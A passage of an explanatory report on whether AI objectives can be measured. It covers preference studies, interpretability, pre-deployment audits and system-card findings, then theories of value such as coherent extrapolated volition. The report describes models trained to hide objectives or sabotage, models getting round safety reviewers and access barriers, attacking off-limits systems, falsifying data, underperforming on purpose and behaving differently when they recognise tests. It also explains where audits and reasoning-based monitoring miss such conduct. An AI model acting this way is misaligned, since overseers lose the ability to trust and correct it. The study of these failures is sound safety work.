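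Mazeika and colleagues infer that models place considerable weight on future value. But the models' answers concern money over five years at most, and the weight they imply for the distant future depends almost entirely on which discount curve holds beyond that. If the hyperbolic curve with a k of 0.004 held for a century, a reward 100 years away would have 1/147 of the weight of an immediate one. An exponential curve that also gives 71% after 100 days would give it about 1/10^53. A preference for money now also needn't apply to lives or civilisations, since money can earn interest.

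These preferences are unstable too. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that some reasoning models switched to later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models consider a deadline. They offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and said the result would count only within one to five years. The small Qwen model still chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of where it appeared in the question. Of the 30 models tested, only strong commercial ones reliably chose the money that would arrive in time.

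### When the outcomes change slightly

A fixed list of outcomes can't show whether a model's preferences extend to outcomes outside the list. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar test this by making the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* gradually better or worse. Each of their 100 "ladders" has seven versions of one outcome, with the original in fourth place. The versions differ in a single respect, such as how severe a recession is.

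They compared every version with each of 30 fixed statements, again asking 20 times per pair. If a model is coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often over the same statement. For example, a model fails on a comparison if it chooses the fourth version over a statement 50% of the time but the better fifth version only 48% of the time, even if it does better with all the other versions.

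The 16 model configurations passed an average of 59.5% of these seven-step comparisons, ranging from 10.1% for a model without post-training to 80.1%. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so the failures did not come from misunderstanding which version was better.

The table shows the pass rates of the six models tested both with and without reasoning before they answered.

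| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six, and helped the smallest GPT-5.4 model most. Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

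The test's scores are a poor basis for ranking models by coherence. To pass a comparison, a model has to get all six steps between the seven versions right, so if each step independently had a 92% chance of going the right way, only 61% of comparisons would pass. But a model also passes if it rejects all seven versions every time, because its choices never move in the wrong direction. The choices of Claude Opus 4.6 changed notably little from version to version, so its high score may partly reflect a lack of response to the improvements.

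Results also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models passed on 68% of comparisons about life and species but only 40% of those about religion and 38% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom.

The finding about capability is not settled. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models avoided tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. But these are preferences between kinds of task, and a model could have consistent preferences of this kind without having consistent preferences about the state of the world.

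### Whether a preferred reward changes behaviour

If a model prefers an outcome, it should be willing to act to bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. The study first elicited their utilities for saving people of different religions and nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The rankings were as consistent as in the earlier study, with a mean held-out accuracy of 0.944.

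They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese text into English. They told the model that each task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Each task had two versions of the prompt, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

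Other comparisons tested whether a prompt could make the models write better or worse at all. In one, half the prompts urged the model to do well because the competition was important. In another, the prompt called the model either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. In the last, the prompt either offered to fund a harmful cause or mentioned no cause.

| Entries compared | How often the first kind won | 95% interval |
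|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. The interval allows for an average advantage of up to 3.6 percentage points over chance, compared with 26.8 points from urging the models to do well. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives, the models did no better than with no stated outcome. The result did not change when the models could reason before writing essays or when the differences in utility were larger.

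One objection is that a model may not believe in the sponsor. Harmful causes made the writing worse even though the sponsor was just as fictional, which suggests that disbelief isn't the full explanation. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so mentioning a harmful cause might make the writing worse whether or not the model believes the offer. Another objection is that a good assistant should do its best for every user, whichever causes it likes. A model that had learned this could have real preferences about the outcomes and still write equally well for all of them. Zhou and Ackerman's result is strong evidence that these preferences don't act as incentives for writing, but weaker evidence that they don't affect anything else.

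Models' preferences do seem to affect some of their behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026, cited by Zhou and Ackerman), Slama, Souly and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, with their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

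Economic games offer a test between these extremes, because a player's choices affect its own payoff. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' stated choices to predict what they would do in the final round of several games, when they had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models obtained for themselves. The effect on the other players and the environment varied by game and model.

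### Reading a ranking as an objective

These results are compatible because they concern different things. A film critic could rank 500 films consistently, yet contradict herself about two slightly different cuts of the same film and write no better a review when promised a ticket to her favourite. We could use her ranking to predict which films she recommends, but we would learn little from it about what she is trying to achieve.

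The high accuracy in *Utility Engineering* is measured on randomly chosen pairs, many of which contain very different things, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike. The versions in a ladder are much closer together. In the Thurstonian model, with the square root again equal to 1, a gap of 2 between two means gives a 98% chance of choosing the better outcome, but a gap of 0.1 gives only 54%. A ranking can therefore be right about nearly every random pair but unreliable about small improvements. But noise of this kind can't fully explain the failures that Ajayi and colleagues found, because models compared the same versions correctly when they saw them side by side. The preferences also seem to depend on what a model is comparing an outcome with.

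A consistent ranking is at most a clue to a system's objective. It shows a regularity in the answers, whereas an objective has to influence what the system brings about. Many objectives can fit the same behaviour, and a questionnaire narrows the possibilities only to the extent that the answers predict actions. Developers can still use the regularity to find biases and compare versions of a model, and they can also train it away. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

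Because rankings failed under small changes to the outcomes, developers shouldn't extend them to outcomes nobody asked about, especially long-run futures, which differ from the 500 outcomes more than those small changes did. Preferences had no effect on writing, so a disturbing preference is not by itself evidence that a model is working toward it. Even so, a preference that affects only advice can have lasting effects. If a model advises ten million donors and its ranking changes the decisions of 2% of them, it redirects 200,000 donations without trying any harder for the causes it prefers.

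A model's ranking of outcomes may also depend more on the situation than on the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that deployment context reshapes a model's preferences. It repeats the method of *Utility Engineering* in five deployment contexts, with 50 outcomes on subjects such as human life, AI power and self-preservation. With so few outcomes, the researchers could ask about all 1,225 pairs in every context and detect small shifts in the ranking. If the same model ranks an outcome differently in two contexts, no single ranking describes what it would pursue in both.

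Behaviour also needs checking when a model's answers are stable. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, found that models gave stable rankings of six qualities of a well-functioning AI system, and that most of the 75 models they compared with people ranked them in much the same order as people did. Models and people both gave low priority to the AI's agency. Lau and colleagues warn that models may not act on the priorities they state.

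### Preferences about the far future

No published study appears to have asked language models to rank long-run futures of humanity or the universe. The asteroid strike in *Utility Engineering* is a single event, and the paper's questions about delay cover at most five years. *Story Imprinting* asked models about ethics and policy, including whether institutions that represent future generations are democratic and whether numerical estimates of extinction risk are informative. The answers show something about a model's attitude to the future, but not which future it would choose.

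Ye and colleagues' test of loyalty to humanity comes closer, because they ask models to take sides between humanity and a more advanced civilisation. But this is the only comparison they make. Their scoring also groups answers in which the model defends humanity with answers in which it sees merit on both sides, so a model that scores zero for disloyalty could be either loyal or undecided.

A proper test would have to describe futures in enough detail to compare them: how many people or other minds exist, how well their lives go, how long this lasts, and who can still change it. It would also have to state what happens otherwise. "Humanity survives for another 10,000 years" is an improvement if the alternative is extinction this century, but a loss if humanity would otherwise last a million years. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, which left the baseline to each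 model's assumptions.

Researchers could then vary one property at a time, as in the ladders, to find out whether a model always prefers more people or longer survival, or whether further increases eventually matter little to it. Four properties with seven levels each would make 2,401 futures. With the sampling rule from *Utility Engineering*, ranking them would require comparing about 54,000 pairs and collecting just over a million answers. Gambles would show how strongly a model prefers one future to another. For example, a model might choose between a flourishing civilisation that is certain to last 1,000 years and an even chance of either extinction or a flourishing civilisation that lasts a million years.

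The test would need to check whether a model is responding to the futures or to the wording. Researchers could describe the same world as "a government that keeps the peace forever" and as "a government that nobody can ever replace". If the model ranked these far apart, it would be reacting to the wording. Researchers would also have to repeat the questions in different deployment contexts, with and without reasoning, and let the model say that it has no preference.

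Finally, researchers would have to compare the ranking with the model's decisions. They could ask the model to divide a research budget, advise a foundation or draft rules for a space settlement, without mentioning the ranking, and check whether its proposals favour the futures it ranked highly. A good match would be evidence that the ranking affects the model's advice. It would be weaker evidence of what the model would do if it had the power to bring those futures about, especially if it recognised the exercise as a test.

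## Looking inside a system and auditing it before deployment

Developers can look for evidence of a model's objective in its answers and actions, but they can also examine its weights and record the activity inside the network while it works. If the objective takes some readable form inside the network, they might find it before they give the system any power.

### What would count as finding an objective

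A network's internal activity is a long list of numbers that changes with every word the network processes. If a pattern in these numbers represents an objective, it should predict what the system chooses in settings unlike the ones where researchers found the pattern. Altering the pattern should also change those choices in the direction the altered objective implies.

A change in behaviour is not enough to show that researchers have found a system's goal, because beliefs and plans affect choices too. For example, a delivery robot might have an internal pattern that seems to represent "arrive quickly". If the pattern does represent that goal, its strength should predict which route the robot takes in a city it has never visited, and weakening it should make the robot accept slower roads but still drive well. If the robot starts hitting kerbs instead, the researchers have damaged its ability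 to drive. If it drives to a different house, they have probably changed its belief about where the customer lives.

Benson-Tilsen would call such a pattern a rudder, and he doubts that every mind has one. A search for one could therefore fail because the tools are poor or because there is no compact pattern to find.

### What each tool can establish

A linear probe, like the ones Mazeika and colleagues trained to predict utilities, can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may store it in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

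A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They don't have to decide in advance what to look for, so they can find signs of an objective that nobody had thought of. But a feature labelled "regulation" may be active only because the conversation is about regulation, whether the model favours or opposes it.

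Steering means adding a fixed pattern to a network's activity and watching how behaviour changes. To find a pattern for honesty, for example, researchers can subtract the activity that goes with dishonest answers from the activity that goes with honest ones. Because steering intervenes in the network, it can show that a pattern affects choices, but it can also create behaviour that was not there before. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they did not have.

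Developers can also inspect the training data, which may show where an aim came from. But the data can't show which of several possible lessons the network learned, as the CoinRun levels and the résumé-and-Tokyo dataset illustrate.

### Maps and plans inside a maze-solving model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moves through small mazes one square at a time. The model receives the whole maze as text and is prompted to reach a goal square. The main tests use 300 mazes, from 7 to 15 squares a side, with ten runs in each.

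One irrelevant feature that distracted the model was a key with no door to open. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key.

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. Each probe took that activity and a square's coordinates, and classified the square as containing the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. In mazes 11 squares wide, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a small neural network 75.7%. The probes rarely missed the goal but often marked several squares around it as the goal too. Their best single guess was on average less than two squares from the true position, even in the largest mazes.

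An inaccurate map of the maze could explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, about 58% would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. The researchers infer that many failures came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a weak pursuit of the goal. That seems plausible, but the 58% needs to be compared with the rate for random moves. In an open maze, two of the four possible moves usually lead toward the goal, so even random moves would often fit the map. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed one, at 87% compared with 83%.

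Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activity just after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. From activity before reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the network contained at least a rough plan before it wrote any reasoning.

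The evidence from interventions was much weaker. The researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in all layers, either where the model read the maze or just before it gave its move. Replacing the activity in a single layer at the places where the probes had worked had no effect. Replacing every layer where the model reads the maze is close to showing it a different maze, so it reveals little about which part of the network matters.

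Even a successful intervention of this kind would have changed only the model's belief about where the goal was. The prompt had assigned the goal itself, and the study examined how the model pursued it. The useless key is a better lead for finding goals that come from training, because the researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If someone found and removed the pattern behind the model's detours to the key, and the detours stopped in new mazes while the model still solved them, they would have found a small objective by both standards.

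### Auditing models with planted objectives

To learn whether an audit works, researchers need models whose hidden aims they already know. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored during training and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what to look for. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the objective. In a later exercise by another group, teams that could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones deliberately underperforming.

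Automated auditors can repeat this auditing game as often as researchers like, whereas a human team can play it only once because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that one of its auditing agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, had found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models.

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and steering users toward emotional attachment. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, with four versions for each behaviour. Some learned from 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess.

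The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each target 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and transcripts from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and many sample answers with openings chosen by a second model | 51.6% |
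| Chat and many user messages written by the target itself | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text by the target | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second model wrote a wide range of prompts and returned all the results. Without that help, the investigator's success rate stayed at about 35%, even with the same methods. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, which the investigator rarely discovered through ordinary chat. When the target wrote the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs.

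Tools that read or alter the network's activity gave mixed results. On models trained with documents and the milder training against confession, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On all models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by more than three points. With sparse features, the investigator identified a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16, but two of the prompting methods succeeded in 15. In another case, the features pointed to the input formats of programming contests, a good clue that the target cheated on coding tests, but the investigator asked only general coding questions and missed the behaviour.

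Success also depended heavily on how the target acquired its behaviour. Across all tools, success averaged 51.3% for the easiest kind of target and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which kind a model with an accidental objective would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their targets are easier than real cases, because a brief, narrow round of training changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a network.

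*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs on new models. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly.

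Working alone, the automated agent flagged only one saboteur. Its summaries of single transcripts almost always recorded the sabotage, but this evidence was lost in the overall report. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misconduct and the rest average 3, the overall average is 3.07, which is hard to distinguish from a harmless model's. The human auditor succeeded because he read the transcripts with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audit would probably expose a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. They don't claim this for models that conceal their aims or recognise the audit.

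### What developers check before release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its main alignment test was an automated audit of the model's behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the best scores of any model so far and says the company extended the audit to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. METR (2026) also examined the model before release, but assessed only how much it might speed up AI research, not its alignment.

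Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Anthropic had raised this rating from very low three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It had become less certain about the risk after learning that some models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations.

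Anthropic also uses evidence from inside its models. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. The model's internal activity indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions while taking them. This helps rule out the innocent explanation that the model simply lacked information about what was forbidden, in which case supplying that information would be enough to fix the problem.

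OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the tests were deliberately difficult and ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies in normal use.

| What OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
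| Attacked an off-limits system when the assigned task was extremely hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused harmful side effects in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misconduct in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |

Outside testers got less favourable results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. This fits OpenAI's explanation that most misconduct in coding happens because models are too eager to finish and treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

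Reuters reported in September 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Nearly all of these checks concern conduct on tasks, but a few look for aims that extend beyond the task. AISI tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research and found no case of it. In Astra's replayed coding tasks, OpenAI flagged no actions as part of a broader misaligned plan, which is its most serious category of misconduct. But OpenAI judges this from the model's written reasoning, so it could miss a plan that the model never wrote down. None of the published checks tests which long-run future a model would bring about if it could.

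Checks on conduct can still justify refusing to release a model, because one that exceeds its authority is unsafe whatever its final goals are. A clean record is harder to interpret. The model might have stayed within its limits because it respected them, because its other aims gave it no reason to cross them, or because it expected someone to be watching.

### Models that recognise tests

Many recent models notice that they are being tested. In runs by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning about 40% to 50% of the time, depending on how long it was set to reason. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks from real work, the share was about 10%, compared with less than 1% in the original conversations.

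Anthropic also checks its models' internal activity for recognition that they are being evaluated. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share of audit transcripts in which an investigator linked this recognition to a concrete choice by the model. The company's four most recent scores range from about a third to just over two-fifths. Some of these choices could be harmless, and cheema complains that Anthropic reveals little about whether recognition makes its newest model, Mythos 5.2, behave better or worse, or by how much.

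A model may be more careful than usual if it expects to be graded, and less careful if it believes nothing around it is real. AISI notes that Astra often considered whether its exercise was a simulation. It adds that if Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that the targets were fake, its attacks would be weaker evidence of how it would act in real situations. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking outside targets.

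Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it thinks a task is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of tests, the measured rate is 0.6%, and a developer who knew the recognition rate could correct for it. But the model may recognise some kinds of test more often than others. If it misbehaves only when it has serious power, and recognises every test that offers it such power, the measured rate is zero. The overall recognition rate therefore matters less than the rate in scenarios where a bad objective would make a difference.

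OpenAI checked whether recognizing tests explained Astra's better record on the coding tasks. After it removed the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks. This is useful evidence about ordinary coding, but the method misses cases where a model recognizes a test without writing that down, which Anthropic found in Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, and concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that don't depend on their reasoning.

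In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider low rates like Astra's substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and the testing had lasted only three days.

### What an argument from test to deployment would need

A test that finds no failures cannot rule out rare ones. When Apollo's prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. If n independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n, which here is about one in 6,700. At that rate, a system would still fail about 1,500 times in ten million such tasks. This limit applies only if later tasks resemble the tested ones, and controlling a country's power supply is very different from labelling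 data.

To get from test results to a claim about a system's objective, developers would also have to show that:

- their audit finds hidden objectives at a known rate in models that acquired them much as the new model might have;
- the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes that a situation is real;
- some internal pattern both predicts its choices in new settings and changes them when altered;
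- its objective will survive later training, long tasks and contact with other systems.

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and their audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of hidden objectives, as the best tool in AuditBench did, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.5%. If it finds 22%, as the average tool did with the hardest targets, the chance falls only to 8%. An audit that found 95% would lower it to 0.6%. Repeating a weak audit helps less than one might expect, because a method that misses an objective once will often miss it again for the same reason.

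Developers have made some progress on the second point through comparisons like OpenAI's. The maze study shows that the third still needs much more work, because researchers could read a model's map and plan but could not reliably use them to change its moves. On the fourth, Anthropic used automated researchers to correct alignment failures in models, but says it did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. It also describes its audit tests as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

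Developers can rely less on knowing a system's objective if they extend its power in small steps and make sure people can undo any damage from each one. Bellot and colleagues' bounds imply that this stops working at the first step that gives the system power nobody can take back. Before taking that step, developers would need evidence about the objective itself.

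## The standard by which a final state is judged

Suppose an audit established beyond doubt that a system's objective was to maximise the number of paperclips. By that objective, a universe of nothing but paperclips would be the best possible. Anyone who calls that universe worthless is using a different standard of value and has to say what it is.

### What "value" refers to

Researchers who write about aligning AI with human values often leave "value" undefined on purpose. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, treats the word as a placeholder for the speaker's goals for the future of intelligent life. People who define it differently can still work on the same technical problems, such as keeping a system's goals stable. "Value" in this sense is the standard by which people judge the results, which is separate from the objective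 they program into the system. If a company built an AI whose only objective was to obey instructions, and it obeyed every instruction with terrible results, the company would have failed.

To judge a final state, though, someone has to fill the placeholder. These are common candidates:

- **Present preferences.** A good future is one that people want now. But people want some things by mistake, like a person who reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water.
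- **Welfare.** A good future is one in which lives go well for those who live them. This can include animals and perhaps AI systems, but it doesn't say how to weigh a few excellent lives against many mediocre ones.
- **A list of goods.** The philosopher William Frankena listed about thirty things worth having for their own sake, including life, health, happiness and beauty. A list can leave something out, and it gives no exchange rates.
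- **Preferences after reflection.** A good future is one that people would want if they understood it and had thought it through.

People who use different standards can judge the same world differently. If everyone spent their life connected to a machine that supplied pleasant experiences, someone who equates welfare with pleasure would rate the result very highly, while someone using Frankena's list would rate it lower because most of the items on the list would be missing.

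### What people would want if they knew more

The last candidate has the most developed theory. Suppose a friend asks for orange juice, and you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade, because your friend would have asked for it if they had known. You have extrapolated your friend's volition by working out what they would want with better information. In Arbital's account, the person would also have considered more arguments and have more self-knowledge and self-control. According to the theory, the good is whatever a person's present way of making decisions would favour after these three changes.

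The theory has to allow for moral mistakes without making morality depend on whatever someone believes. The article compares goodness to the number of apples on a table. People can miscount, and a pill that makes you see seven apples doesn't change how many there are. Similarly, a pill that made you want to commit murder would not make murder right, because the standard depends on what you would conclude starting from the mind you have now. A paperclip maximiser need not be mistaken about any of this, since it acts on something else.

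An old objection, from the philosopher G. E. Moore, is that if "good" just meant "what I would want after reflection", it would be trivial to ask whether what I would want after reflection is good, and the question doesn't seem trivial. The reply is that two things can be identical without this being obvious. For example, whether water is H₂O was an open question until people discovered that it is. This reply answers Moore's objection but doesn't show that the theory is true.

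### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed using this idea as the target for a superintelligent AI. The AI would predict what humanity would want under four changes, and act where people's wishes then agreed:

- **If people knew more.** Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so his volition is for box B.
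- **If they thought faster.** With another week to think, someone might find a much simpler way to get what they want.
- **If they were more the people they wished they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves it out.
- **If they had grown up further together.** The AI predicts how people would influence one another, not what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

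The AI would also track how unpredictable the result was, how far people's wishes contradicted themselves, and how hard the result would be to explain to people today. All three would weaken the case for acting much more than the case for preventing something. Suppose there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

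He called the scheme an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that could replace itself with whatever people turned out to want instead. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI was supposed to stop safely and visibly. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* calls the proposal far too difficult for the first advanced AI and suggests it for a later one.

### When reflective people disagree

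People's wishes may still conflict after all this reflection. Arbital proposes that the AI act on what people agree about and leave the rest alone. If nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips but people would disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and ignore the second. This works less well when people disagree about whether they may create artificial minds and make them suffer, because an AI that leaves the matter alone lets it happen.

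A strong preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60% under this scheme, unlike in a simple majority vote. Bostrom's parliamentary model is one way to arrange this. Delegates for different views bargain, and each can concentrate their limited influence on the issues that matter most to them. A small group that cared intensely about animals might then protect them even if the majority were indifferent.

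However, the result of bargaining depends on what happens if it fails. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a serious flaw in the version where failure means that a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people would sincerely like to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, a failed negotiation has an expected value of

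0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

They would be better off accepting an agreement that gave them nothing, so the 1% could take the whole future in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note added in 2023.

The majority could also be selfish. Perhaps 90% of people, after any reasonable process of reflection, would endorse a world in which they had rights but could own and hurt artificial people. For this case, the article proposes a yes-or-no vote on the result, decided by the extrapolated wishes of everyone who contributed to the project. If the vote was no, the AI would repeat the process, leaving out any part of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. After a second no, it would shut down. This protects artificial people only if the contributors are less selfish than the majority, and it makes the contributors' wishes part of the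 standard.

### The order of reflection

Even one person's reflection might not lead to a single conclusion. Suppose two books argue for opposite ways of life, and each is convincing enough that whoever reads it first finds the other unpersuasive. Someone who has read both has the same information in either order, but their conclusion depends on which they read first, and more information can't settle which order is right.

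The philosopher David Sobel raised related objections to theories that define a person's good as the advice of an idealised version of that person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* examines four of them:

- A person changes over time, so there are many idealised versions, and they may give conflicting advice.
- Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one can bias a person's judgement of another. An adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but when all the memories returned, it might be unable to weigh them fairly.
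- The adviser might go mad from the process.
- An adviser accustomed to perfection might decide that its ordinary counterpart was better off dead.

The article proposes another parliament, made up of versions of one person who started from different ages and developed along different paths. They vote and trade with one another, so no single version has to speak for the person or remember every life. This answers the first three objections but not the fourth. It also matters how the members are chosen. If most paths of development led to insanity, choosing members at random would produce "a vote by the mad".

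Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results, and doesn't mind as long as each is a nice place to live. That is reasonable if every result would be good, but to know this, people would need a standard that did not come from the procedure. They would then be judging the results by what they value now.

### Whose wishes count

Someone must first decide whose wishes the AI will extrapolate. Yudkowsky chose all humans alive at the time. Arbital gives two reasons not to include other mammals in the starting group. If people ought to care about animals, their extrapolated wishes will reflect this, and if they ought not to, including animals from the start would build in a mistake. Extrapolated animals might also want something very strange.

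The same argument could justify including only the developers, because if they ought to care about everyone else, their own extrapolated wishes would include that concern. The article acknowledges this and defends including everyone alive on practical grounds. Living people can support or oppose the project, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary they could all accept. The article also includes small children and isolated tribes, who can't oppose the project, partly because ignoring them would be unkind.

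A commenter doubted that this boundary is obvious. Others could argue for counting everyone who has ever lived, counting future generations, or weighting people by their present influence. Giving each living person an equal say would also take most of the influence from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

In Yudkowsky's best argument for including everyone, programmers imagine what they would advise someone whose values they abhor. An Islamist terrorist and an atheist could hardly tell each other to build an AI that served only the adviser's side, but both could recommend including the whole world. The argument works against any group that wants to extrapolate only its own values, but it applies less to animals and future people, who have no programmers to give or receive advice.

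### Why one exact ranking may be impossible

Even if these problems were solved and everyone agreed that welfare was what mattered, there might still be no acceptable way to rank all possible populations. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* draws on results in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of these results, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be illustrated with four populations. Welfare is on a scale where 100 is an excellent life and a life just above 0 is barely worth living.

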